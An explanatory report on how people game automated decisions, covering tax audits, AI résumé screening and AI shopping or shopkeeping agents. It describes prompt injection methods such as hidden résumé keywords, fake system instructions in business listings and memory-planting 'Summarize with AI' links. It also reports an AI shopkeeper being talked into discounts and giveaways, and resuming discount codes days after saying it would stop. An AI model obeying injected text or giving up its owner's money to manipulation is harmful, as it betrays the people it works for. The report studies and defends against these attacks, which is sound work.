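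A tax authority can use a score to select most audits and choose a few at random. Under Italy's sector studies, businesses that met their targets were exempt from the system's own audits, so those audits could reveal nothing about false inputs among them. Auditing a small random sample of returns that looked compliant would have provided that evidence. Battaglini and colleagues also had to work around the fact that an algorithm learns only from taxpayers whom inspectors previously thought worth auditing. Random audits would help with this problem too.

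Random audits may deter less evasion if the authority announces them as research. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021), an Italian study, argues that taxpayers who know they were picked at random for research see the audit as weaker evidence of their usual risk of being audited than an ordinary audit would be.

### Third-party records and penalties

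Third-party records make an input harder to falsify, because a taxpayer who wants to lie about it needs the other party's help. They work well when they cover nearly everything that determines the tax. Carrillo and colleagues note that most Americans report their wages accurately, knowing that the government would almost certainly detect a discrepancy. Di Gregorio and colleagues cite estimates that people in Italy and Denmark may hide more than 40% of the individual income that no third party reports.

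Checking only some inputs achieves much less, as happened in Ecuador. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments could let companies deduct only costs that are easy to verify, or could tax turnover instead of profit. Either change would remove the unchecked input from the calculation, just as Björkegren's team considered dropping phone behaviours that were easy to change. However, companies with genuine but undocumented costs would then pay too much tax. Companies may also respond by creating fewer records, for example by selling more to customers who don't ask for an invoice.

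Penalties depend on the other defences because an authority can't punish what it hasn't found. The other defences also depend on penalties. Ecuador's tax authority had detected the missing revenue and told the companies, but at least four in five didn't file a corrected return. Bargaining weakens penalties. In Italy, officials could reduce what a business owed by so much that it paid less than the original tax.

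A penalty must also apply to the input that people falsify. For years, Italy's tax authority used its sector studies to threaten businesses that declared too little turnover, but it hardly ever checked the floor areas and costs from which the software calculated the turnover target. The 2007 budget law introduced specific penalties for false inputs, and the authority announced a campaign to audit them. It also began using indicators to spot implausible figures for stock and equipment. These measures came nine years after businesses received software that showed them exactly how much each false entry would change their target.

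## Job applicants assessed by AI

Job applicants rarely know what an employer's software rewards, unlike the Italian businesses that could see their turnover target on a screen. Many applicants can't even tell whether software is assessing them, so they act on guesses.

### Changing only the judge

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, that tested whether people present themselves differently to an AI than to a person. Most were online experiments that varied only the assessor.

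In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The team told each of them, at random, that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, but deliberately gave no details of it. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me". The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Assessed by AI | Assessed by a person |
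|---|---|---|
| Analytical approach | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Intuitive approach | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| Belief that the assessor favours analytical traits | 5.79 | 4.19 |

When assessed by AI, people stressed their analytical side and played down their intuition, apparently because they thought an AI would value analysis more. The same effect appeared in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans. It was stronger among younger people and not detectable above about age 62. Knowing more about AI didn't noticeably change it.

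Participants can inflate a rating without giving anything up, so the team also used a ranking task, in which placing one attribute higher means placing another lower. They told 1,789 online workers, truthfully, that their answers would determine whether they got into a research pool. The workers ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 18 if the two kinds are balanced and 26 if they all come last. The median sum was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for people who expected a person. This effect is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones, but statistically very clear.

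To test whether the belief about AI causes the effect, the team tried to change that belief. In another study with the ranking task, some of the people facing an algorithm first had to write a reason why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Their median was 21, compared with 19 for others facing an algorithm and 20 for people facing a person. More people dropped out of the writing group, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the effect reversed, as one would expect if people were trying to show what they thought the judge would reward.

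The evidence from real job applications is weaker. The team advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Among the 278 freelancers who applied, those applying to the AI-assessed job rated themselves slightly more analytical (4.41 against 4.02, p = 0.042), but the team couldn't guarantee random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were a little more likely to say they had adapted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.12). Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, says that the company's software doesn't use AI, so some of these applicants may have adapted their behaviour because they wrongly believed an AI was assessing them.

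### Who would get the job

Another experiment had participants describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. An AI assessed some of them one time and a person the other, and their average analytical score was 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the person. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer selected everyone scoring above 6, 27% of participants would have passed only when assessed by AI.

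No employer set this cutoff and nobody was hired. The cutoff is also close to the average score, so a small shift in scores moves many people across it, although the team reports similar patterns for other cutoffs. Some of the 27% would probably have crossed it anyway, because people rarely answer the same questions identically on different days. The figure is best read as evidence that a modest change in average answers can alter many individual results, not as an estimate of how many real jobs go to different people.

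The same experiment included a group who described themselves without any mention of an assessor. Their average score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people told that a person would assess them and 5.85 for people told that an AI would. If the answers without an assessor are closest to the truth, people exaggerated for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. The higher scores for the AI reflect gaming, because reading that an AI will assess them doesn't make people more analytical.

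### Leaving the final decision to a person

Many employers tell applicants that an AI will assess them but a person will make the final decision. Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement by giving 2,330 people the ranking task. The median was 18 for people who expected only an AI, 20 for those who expected only a person, and 19 for those who expected an AI in the first stages and a person at the end. All three differences were statistically significant.

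This is a rare direct test of whether involving a person reduces gaming, and doing so removed roughly half of the effect. The rest may have remained partly because applicants assumed they had to get past the AI before a person would see them. An employer that lets software reject applicants, and has a manager choose only among those left, has given the software autonomy over most of the decisions.

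Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to be open about their use of AI and the criteria it applies. This would correct applicants' mistaken guesses, but it would also tell them what to aim for. The people who had just argued that an algorithm might value intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than those assessed by a person did, so changing their beliefs about the algorithm replaced one distortion with another. Openness seems safer when applicants are judged on something hard to fake, such as a work sample, than when they are judged on their descriptions of themselves.

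### Are people less honest with machines?

Applicants may feel freer to mislead a machine than a person. In two experiments with 848 people in total, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2020, *Honesty in the digital age*) found that people cheated for money about three times more when they dealt with a machine than with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. People dealing with a human were especially reluctant to report suspiciously lucky results, which suggests that they cared what the other person thought of them.

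Nobody could have caught a lie in that research. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, a check could expose lies, and whether a human or a machine did the checking made little difference to people's honesty, as long as they knew the rules. People's extra dishonesty towards machines may therefore matter mainly for claims that no one will check, such as a self-rating on an online form, and less for a degree that the employer verifies with the university.

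In Cohn's second experiment, dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine when they had an opportunity to cheat. If the same is true of job applicants, an employer that replaces interviews with software might attract more candidates who are dishonest, even if the switch doesn't make anyone less honest.

Participants in the studies by Goergen and colleagues seem to have been guessing what the AI wanted, much as the phone users in Nairobi guessed at a secret formula. Reduced honesty doesn't explain the results very well, because people who merely felt freer to exaggerate would have claimed more of every attractive quality. But participants facing an AI claimed less intuition, and in one study they also rated themselves lower on creativity and on the effort they put into tasks.

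AI can also make people more honest. Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung on video interviews, in which candidates faked more or less depending on how the AI appeared to them and whether a human interviewer was involved.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Some applicants try to influence the software directly by adding résumé text that a program can read but a person can't see. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads in order to steer its output. Prompt injections can also target other systems, such as AI agents that shop for their owners.

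*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%, from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of the résumés searched, 83,277 dated from July 2024 to November 2025 and came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

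In the older set, between 0.6 and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text from late 2019 to the end of 2023. There was no clear increase in the first year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more afraid of getting caught, but they had no data to test either explanation. The share also declined in the newer set, but the estimated number of résumés with hidden text still grew because hireEZ was receiving more résumés.

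In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text consists only of professional content, most often lists of skills, which the applicant presumably hopes the software will match to the job description. Such cases already appeared in 2019, when many employers used simpler keyword searches. Hidden instructions to the AI made up 9.5% of cases in the newer set and 4.3% in the older one, or about 140 résumés altogether, one in 1,400.

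A hidden list of skills may be true. An applicant may know a programming language but lack room to mention it. The hidden text then gives the software more accurate information about them, as when Dana moves her own savings from another bank. De-identified résumés can't show how often this happens.

### How reliable is the 1%?

The detector first uses simple rules to find text that is in the file but barely visible on the page, then uses a language model to judge whether someone hid it on purpose. To check the results, Zhang and colleagues built a second detector, which compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from that page. They ran both on 62,029 résumés and examined samples by hand.

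| Flagged by | Résumés | Examined by hand | Deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, they estimate that 86.1% of the main detector's alarms were correct, compared with 92.7% of the second detector's. They used the main detector for the full count because it cost about $20 for all the résumés, while the second would have cost $2,680.

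They describe the 1% as a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but the count also includes false alarms. If 86.1% of the 2,030 cases are genuine, about 1,750 remain, or 0.9% of all résumés. Finding no cases in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés is reassuring, but up to 3% of all unflagged résumés could still be missed cases. The true share is probably close to 1%, but it could be a few times higher.

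The rules in the first step flag roughly 2% of résumés, including some flagged for watermarks, decorative text or leftovers from file conversion, so a count that skipped the second step would be about twice as high. General-purpose detectors are even less consistent. In a test on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text, one detector found 87 of the 100 but flagged nearly every résumé, for a precision of only 0.9%. Two others found only 7 and 5, because they look for instructions and most applicants hide keywords. Any published figure depends heavily on whether it counts all invisible text, only text that someone hid deliberately, or only instructions to the AI.

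All the résumés came from one company, which has built both detectors into its products. The study also has no data on who got an interview, so it can't show whether the hidden text worked.

### When added text changes a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on rankings. They asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, then added a sentence to one or more of the résumés. The sentence either praised the applicant or told the model to rank that applicant above the others, but never mentioned a new qualification. In some tests, all ten applicants had five years' experience. In others, half had five years' experience and half had ten.

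The table shows how many places an applicant rose on average when nobody else added anything.

| Applicant | Added text | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal to the others | Instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced half | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced half | Instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| More experienced half | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
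| More experienced half | Instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Among ten equal applicants, the average starting position is 5.5, so nobody can gain more than 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek's model, the average gain was close to that maximum. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed instructions.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the effect of manipulation, and that weaker applicants only occasionally overtake stronger ones. This conclusion fits the results for praise better than the results for instructions. If DeepSeek's model normally ranked the five less experienced applicants in the bottom five places, their average position would be eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places from there would take an applicant almost to the top.

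The advantage shrinks as more applicants add hidden text. With DeepSeek's model, it had almost disappeared once eight of the ten equal applicants had added the text. If all ten do it, the average gain must be zero, because only one applicant can come first. Until then, honest applicants lose the places that others gain. At the rate of about 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, an applicant who added hidden text would usually be the only one in a pool of ten to do so.

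The test used one job, one measure of quality and two models that are no longer among the strongest. It also left out keywords, the kind of text that applicants most often hide. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested hidden keywords using real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They had language models rate applicants as no match, a potential match or a strong match. In ten of the twelve model settings, hidden keywords raised the rating in only 7 to 23% of cases. Some of these increases might have happened anyway, since language models don't always give the same answer twice.

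The two exceptions were versions of GPT-5 set to do very little reasoning, where keywords worked in 82% and 94% of cases. With more reasoning, the smaller version's rate fell from 94% to 9%. An employer that turns reasoning down to save money could therefore make its screening much easier to game without noticing any difference on honest résumés.

Defences can hurt honest applicants too. Mu and colleagues added a warning to the model's instructions and trained it further to recognise foreign instructions. This cut the average success rate of four kinds of added text from 42% to 16%, but the share of unaltered applications that the model accepted also fell, from 46% to 27%. The theoretical lender who raised a cutoff to stop gaming faced the same trade-off between accuracy and the burden on honest people.

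For most honest applicants, the employer's choice of model may matter more than anyone's hidden text. Mu's team had three models rate the same 463 pairs of applicants and jobs, with no text added. All three gave the same rating to only 21% of the pairs. One model rated 80% of the applicants as at least a potential match, and another only 20%.

Hidden text doesn't influence a recruiter who reads the résumé on screen, but the recruiter can't detect it either. If the recruiter reads only the résumés that the software ranked highest, hidden text may already have determined which ones those are. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text is a better safeguard than asking someone to look harder, and the main detector costs only a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

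### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Applicants can also have an AI write their cover letters, without hiding anything from the software. Employers used to learn something from a well-tailored letter because it took effort. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. Able workers will put in more effort if they find it easier or have more to gain from it, and employers can then recognise them by the result. The signal fails if everybody can produce it easily.

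Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covers the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared applications from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

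To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same applicant got no points for tailoring. The final score runs from 0 to 18. They also recorded how long each applicant took between opening the job description and applying.

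| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a much better proposal | $26 | $15 |

The scores, times and prices in the "after" column come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. In the last row, "much better" means a score one standard deviation higher. The figures come from a statistical model of which applicant each employer chose, given the applicants' prices, reputations, countries and how quickly they found the job.

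That row understates the change because scores varied more after ChatGPT, so a standard deviation covered more points. Each additional point was worth about $9 to the employer before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards. The abstract says that employers had a high willingness to pay for tailored applications before language models "but not after". In the estimates, however, the value per point fell by about two thirds, so proposals still had some value.

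Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to care about proposals. A given freelancer's applications scored higher when they spent longer on them, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower, and after ChatGPT a high score no longer predicted that a hired freelancer would do the job well. Only 14% of later applications used the site's tool. Other applicants may have used ChatGPT elsewhere, but the data don't record that.

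Employers on the site chose freelancers themselves, and its ranking algorithm ignored the content of proposals. Applicants could still game the process without learning a secret rule, because tailoring a letter had come to take almost no effort. The human readers were no better protected than a machine would have been, which is evidence against treating autonomy as the main cause of gaming.

### What the simulation adds

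The data shows that proposals lost much of their value, but not whether employers ended up hiring worse freelancers. Other things changed too. Freelancers may have become more productive with AI, and employers may have stopped posting jobs that AI could do. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if written proposals disappeared and nothing else changed.

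In the simulation, employers hire freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5% and the number of jobs filled by 1.5%. Freelancers are about 4% worse off overall, while employers are less than 1% better off, because lower pay makes up for weaker workers.

Able freelancers lose because they tend to charge more. Without a letter to justify a higher price, they have to compete with cheaper, less able freelancers. The rest of a freelancer's profile is little help to employers, since reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

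Nobody tested the freelancers' ability. The model estimates it from their prices and the time they spent on proposals, assuming that effort is easier for able people. The simulation also removes all the information in proposals, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The 19% and 14% are therefore better treated as estimates of what would happen if the signal were lost completely than as measurements of what has happened. Winning bids fell by about 5% on average after ChatGPT's release, as in the simulation, but bids in general fell by about 4%, so this is weak confirmation.

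Applicants may gain little from better cover letters, even where the letters still count. *Labor market signals*, a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had less influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more highly. This helps an honest writer only if the recruiter can tell that a person wrote the letter.

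Employers can replace the cover letter with something that is still hard to fake. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the full contract, and the article also mentions live interviews and tests. All of these take employers' time, which is scarce when, as Galdin says, around 60 applications arrive within a few minutes. An employer would probably still need software to choose who gets the trial.

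## AI agents that buy and sell for their owners

An AI agent that trades can give away its owner's money, whereas résumé-screening software only ranks applicants. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a checkout system, so it can carry out a task over many steps. People who deal with it write to it in ordinary language instead of filling in a form, and they can ask for anything.

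### A shop that took requests by chat

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

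Anthropic employees wrote to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service, and talked it into issuing numerous discount codes. Many other customers then used those codes to get their own quoted prices reduced. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. If a shop buys an item for $3 and prices it at $4, that discount removes the whole profit. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius said it would stop issuing codes, but it was offering them again within days.

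The shop lost money only partly because of gaming. Claudius also made ordinary business mistakes. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, because it had quoted prices without checking its costs. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Claudius refused employees' requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. But Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to other requests, such as those for discounts. A model that refuses dangerous requests can therefore still be talked into a bad deal.

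### New tools and an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, an AI shopkeeper running on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions.

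The shop now rarely had a week with a loss. After Seymour Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, and counts the required procedures among the most useful changes.

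Anthropic made several changes at once and did not keep a shop running under the old setup for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Employees had also started to tire of asking for discounts, which would have led to fewer of them even if Claudius had not improved.

Some employees tried other tricks. One proposed a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. In January, the shop and the employee would settle the difference between that and the actual price. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140 without buying any. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, someone claimed without evidence that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius believed it, then confused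 naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to retake control.

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks because the reporters had tricked it into giving everything away. Futurism describes a version with both Claudius and Seymour Cash, so adding a supervising agent evidently didn't prevent the failure. Because the reporters tried both setups, the total loss doesn't show whether the second was any better than the first. The trial suggests that an agent's good results among colleagues who have lost interest in cheating it are poor evidence of how it will cope with new customers who want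 to cheat it.

### Markets where both sides are AI agents

Project Vend was a demonstration with one shopkeeper at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compares models under controlled conditions in a simulated market. Customers' AI agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' AI agents, and pay for an order. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as live music, and an order missing even one of them is worth nothing to that customer. If the average price of a meal is $20, the right meal is worth $40 to the customer, who gains $20 by buying it for $20. A customer whose agent falls for a false claim and pays $20 for the wrong meal loses $20.

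The team added different kinds of manipulation to businesses' descriptions. Some descriptions included fake awards or made-up happy customers, and others included warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. The rest contained prompt injections. The basic version was a fake system instruction to choose that business, and the stronger one was an emergency notice that competitors had E. coli outbreaks or were under FBI investigation.

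The manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulating business when it used prompt injections. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

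But every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Even in the least biased result, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A restaurant that couldn't fool Sonnet 4.5 with a fake award could therefore win its business honestly by replying quickly, even though speed has nothing to do with the quality of the food.

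More choice didn't protect customers either. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor offer first and accept it. The simulated traders couldn't learn from earlier rounds, so the study doesn't show whether sellers would find better tricks over time or buyers would become more suspicious.

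### What moves a shopping agent

Position and labels also affect what AI agents choose on an ordinary shopping page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock page with eight products copied from Amazon, in two rows of four, and told them to choose one for a typical person. For each of eight types of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

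They estimated how much each change multiplies the odds that an agent picks a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" multiplies them by about 2.9. If the agent buys a product 10% of the time, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. The label raises them to 0.32, which is a 24% chance. The table gives the new chance for a product that starts at 10%. The review figures are calculated from the published estimates.

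| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

A seller who pays for fake reviews would thus gain from all three models, but most from GPT-4.1. The best position also depends on the model. An agent choosing among eight identical products would pick each one 12.5% of the time if position made no difference. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would pick it only 11% of the time and prefer the one to its right (27%). Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they had similar biases when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

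To test wording, Allouah's team had another AI rewrite one product's description in each category, using the competitors' market shares but without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was statistically significant in only a quarter of the 24 combinations of product and model, and the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover sold to Gemini. None of the products had improved, though some of the gains may have come from clearer descriptions rather than gaming.

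But sellers can't rely on one trick for long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. In a later version of their paper's abstract, Allouah and colleagues describe the agents' preferences as unstable. This instability makes AI buyers harder to game, but an honest seller can also lose customers overnight without changing anything.

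The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison. Allouah and colleagues cite research showing that people also favour products near the top and those with a platform's endorsement, and the agents responded to price about as strongly as people do. So the results show that sellers can influence AI buyers, but not that they can influence AI buyers more than human ones.

### Links that plant a recommendation

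Some companies already try to influence AI assistants outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this instruction in its memory, it may favour the company whenever the reader later asks for advice on a related purchase.

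Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available. A planted memory could affect many later decisions, while hidden text in a résumé can affect only those that use that résumé. The reader has little reason to connect a recommendation with a button they clicked weeks before.

Microsoft counted attempts to steer AI recommendations but did not measure how many purchases they changed. There is good evidence that businesses want to steer these recommendations and are willing to deceive readers to do it. Whether it works may depend heavily on the assistant, as it did in *Magentic Marketplace*.

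### How a conversation differs from a score

The owner of an AI shopkeeper can't list its inputs and estimate how hard each is to manipulate, as Dana's lender can with its three, because any sentence the AI reads might affect the outcome. For example, Anthropic would probably not have thought to test its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, on onion contracts.

Attempts also take very little time or money. Raising a bank balance takes $400, while a message to a shopkeeper takes a few seconds, and the customer usually loses nothing if refused. If a trick has a 1 in 100 chance of working and each try is independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI can write all 300 messages. Staff at the European bank could also retry by resubmitting loan forms, but each attempt was limited to the boxes on the form.

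Once a trick works, anyone who has the wording can copy it immediately. In the first phase of Project Vend, discount codes spread from one customer to others this way. The same message may also work in every other shop that uses the same model with similar instructions.

Gaming isn't inevitable even when the input is language. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the written manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace*, although it also ran Claudius for part of the second phase, when customers could keep talking to it for months. All of these results come from models available by the end of 2025, and newer models may resist tricks that worked on older ones.

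### Limits on what an agent may commit to

An owner can also accept that customers will sometimes fool the agent, and limit what they gain. An ordinary vending machine has fixed prices, so nobody argues with it. If the checkout software refuses any sale below cost, a customer who persuades the agent to offer one still can't complete it. With that rule and a $50 weekly cap on refunds, credits and free items, the newsroom shop could have lost at most $150 on such concessions in three weeks.

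The limit has to be in software that the agent can't change. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to set any price below a 50% margin and to get its approval for all financial decisions, but customers could get around these rules because both the rules and their enforcement depended on language models.

The limit also has to cover the right actions. In the second phase, Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself and had to check with a person before buying anything, but it had no such check on sales, where employees got their discounts and refunds. A spending limit might also have missed the onion contract, since the shop would have spent nothing when it signed. An owner can't think of every deal to forbid, so it seems safer to list the kinds an agent may make and send everything else to a person. A cap should apply to all customers together, or they will split one large request into many small ones.

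Under these measures, the agent can still choose stock, find suppliers, answer questions and sell at normal prices without approval. Fixed prices prevent it from charging more for popular items, but Claudius did that only once in the first phase, when it raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. A weekly cap on refunds is harder on honest customers, because if tricksters use it up by Tuesday, someone with a faulty product has to wait for a person to look at the case.

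Bansal and colleagues similarly recommend that people keep control of critical actions, especially in high-stakes purchases, and give agents more autonomy as they prove trustworthy.

Spending limits protect buyers less well than sellers. If an owner lets an agent spend up to $100 on shoes, a seller may persuade it to pay $95 for a pair no better than one that sells for $60. The purchase is within the limit and looks normal, so it wouldn't trigger a review. An experiment on bargaining suggests that the owner may never notice.

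In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees in December 2025. Each agent had a $100 budget and needed no approval for its deals. The company ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one of those two versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Nobody was trying to trick the agents, and instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices. The budget kept each person's losses small but didn't help them notice that a better agent would have got them a better deal.

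## What the law requires of automated decisions

Anthropic could give its AI shopkeeper as much freedom as it liked because it was mostly risking its own money. A lender, employer or welfare office that lets software make decisions about other people has to follow laws on automated decisions. Few of these laws mention gaming, but they may require someone to estimate how much of it to expect before the software is allowed to decide alone. They may also make gaming easier by requiring the organisation to explain its decision rule.

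### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But there are wide exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. These rights help people whom the system wrongly refused, but they don't help a lender whose system wrongly approved someone.

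In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether Article 22 covers a company that only supplies scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to tell her which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, if so, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

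The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it when they decide whether to grant a contract, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. The Court left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*.

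Suppose Dana's loan officer signs every decision but follows an outside company's score in 98 cases out of 100. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself may well count as the decision. This seems right as far as gaming is concerned, since a reviewer who merely repeats the score gives the lender no extra protection.

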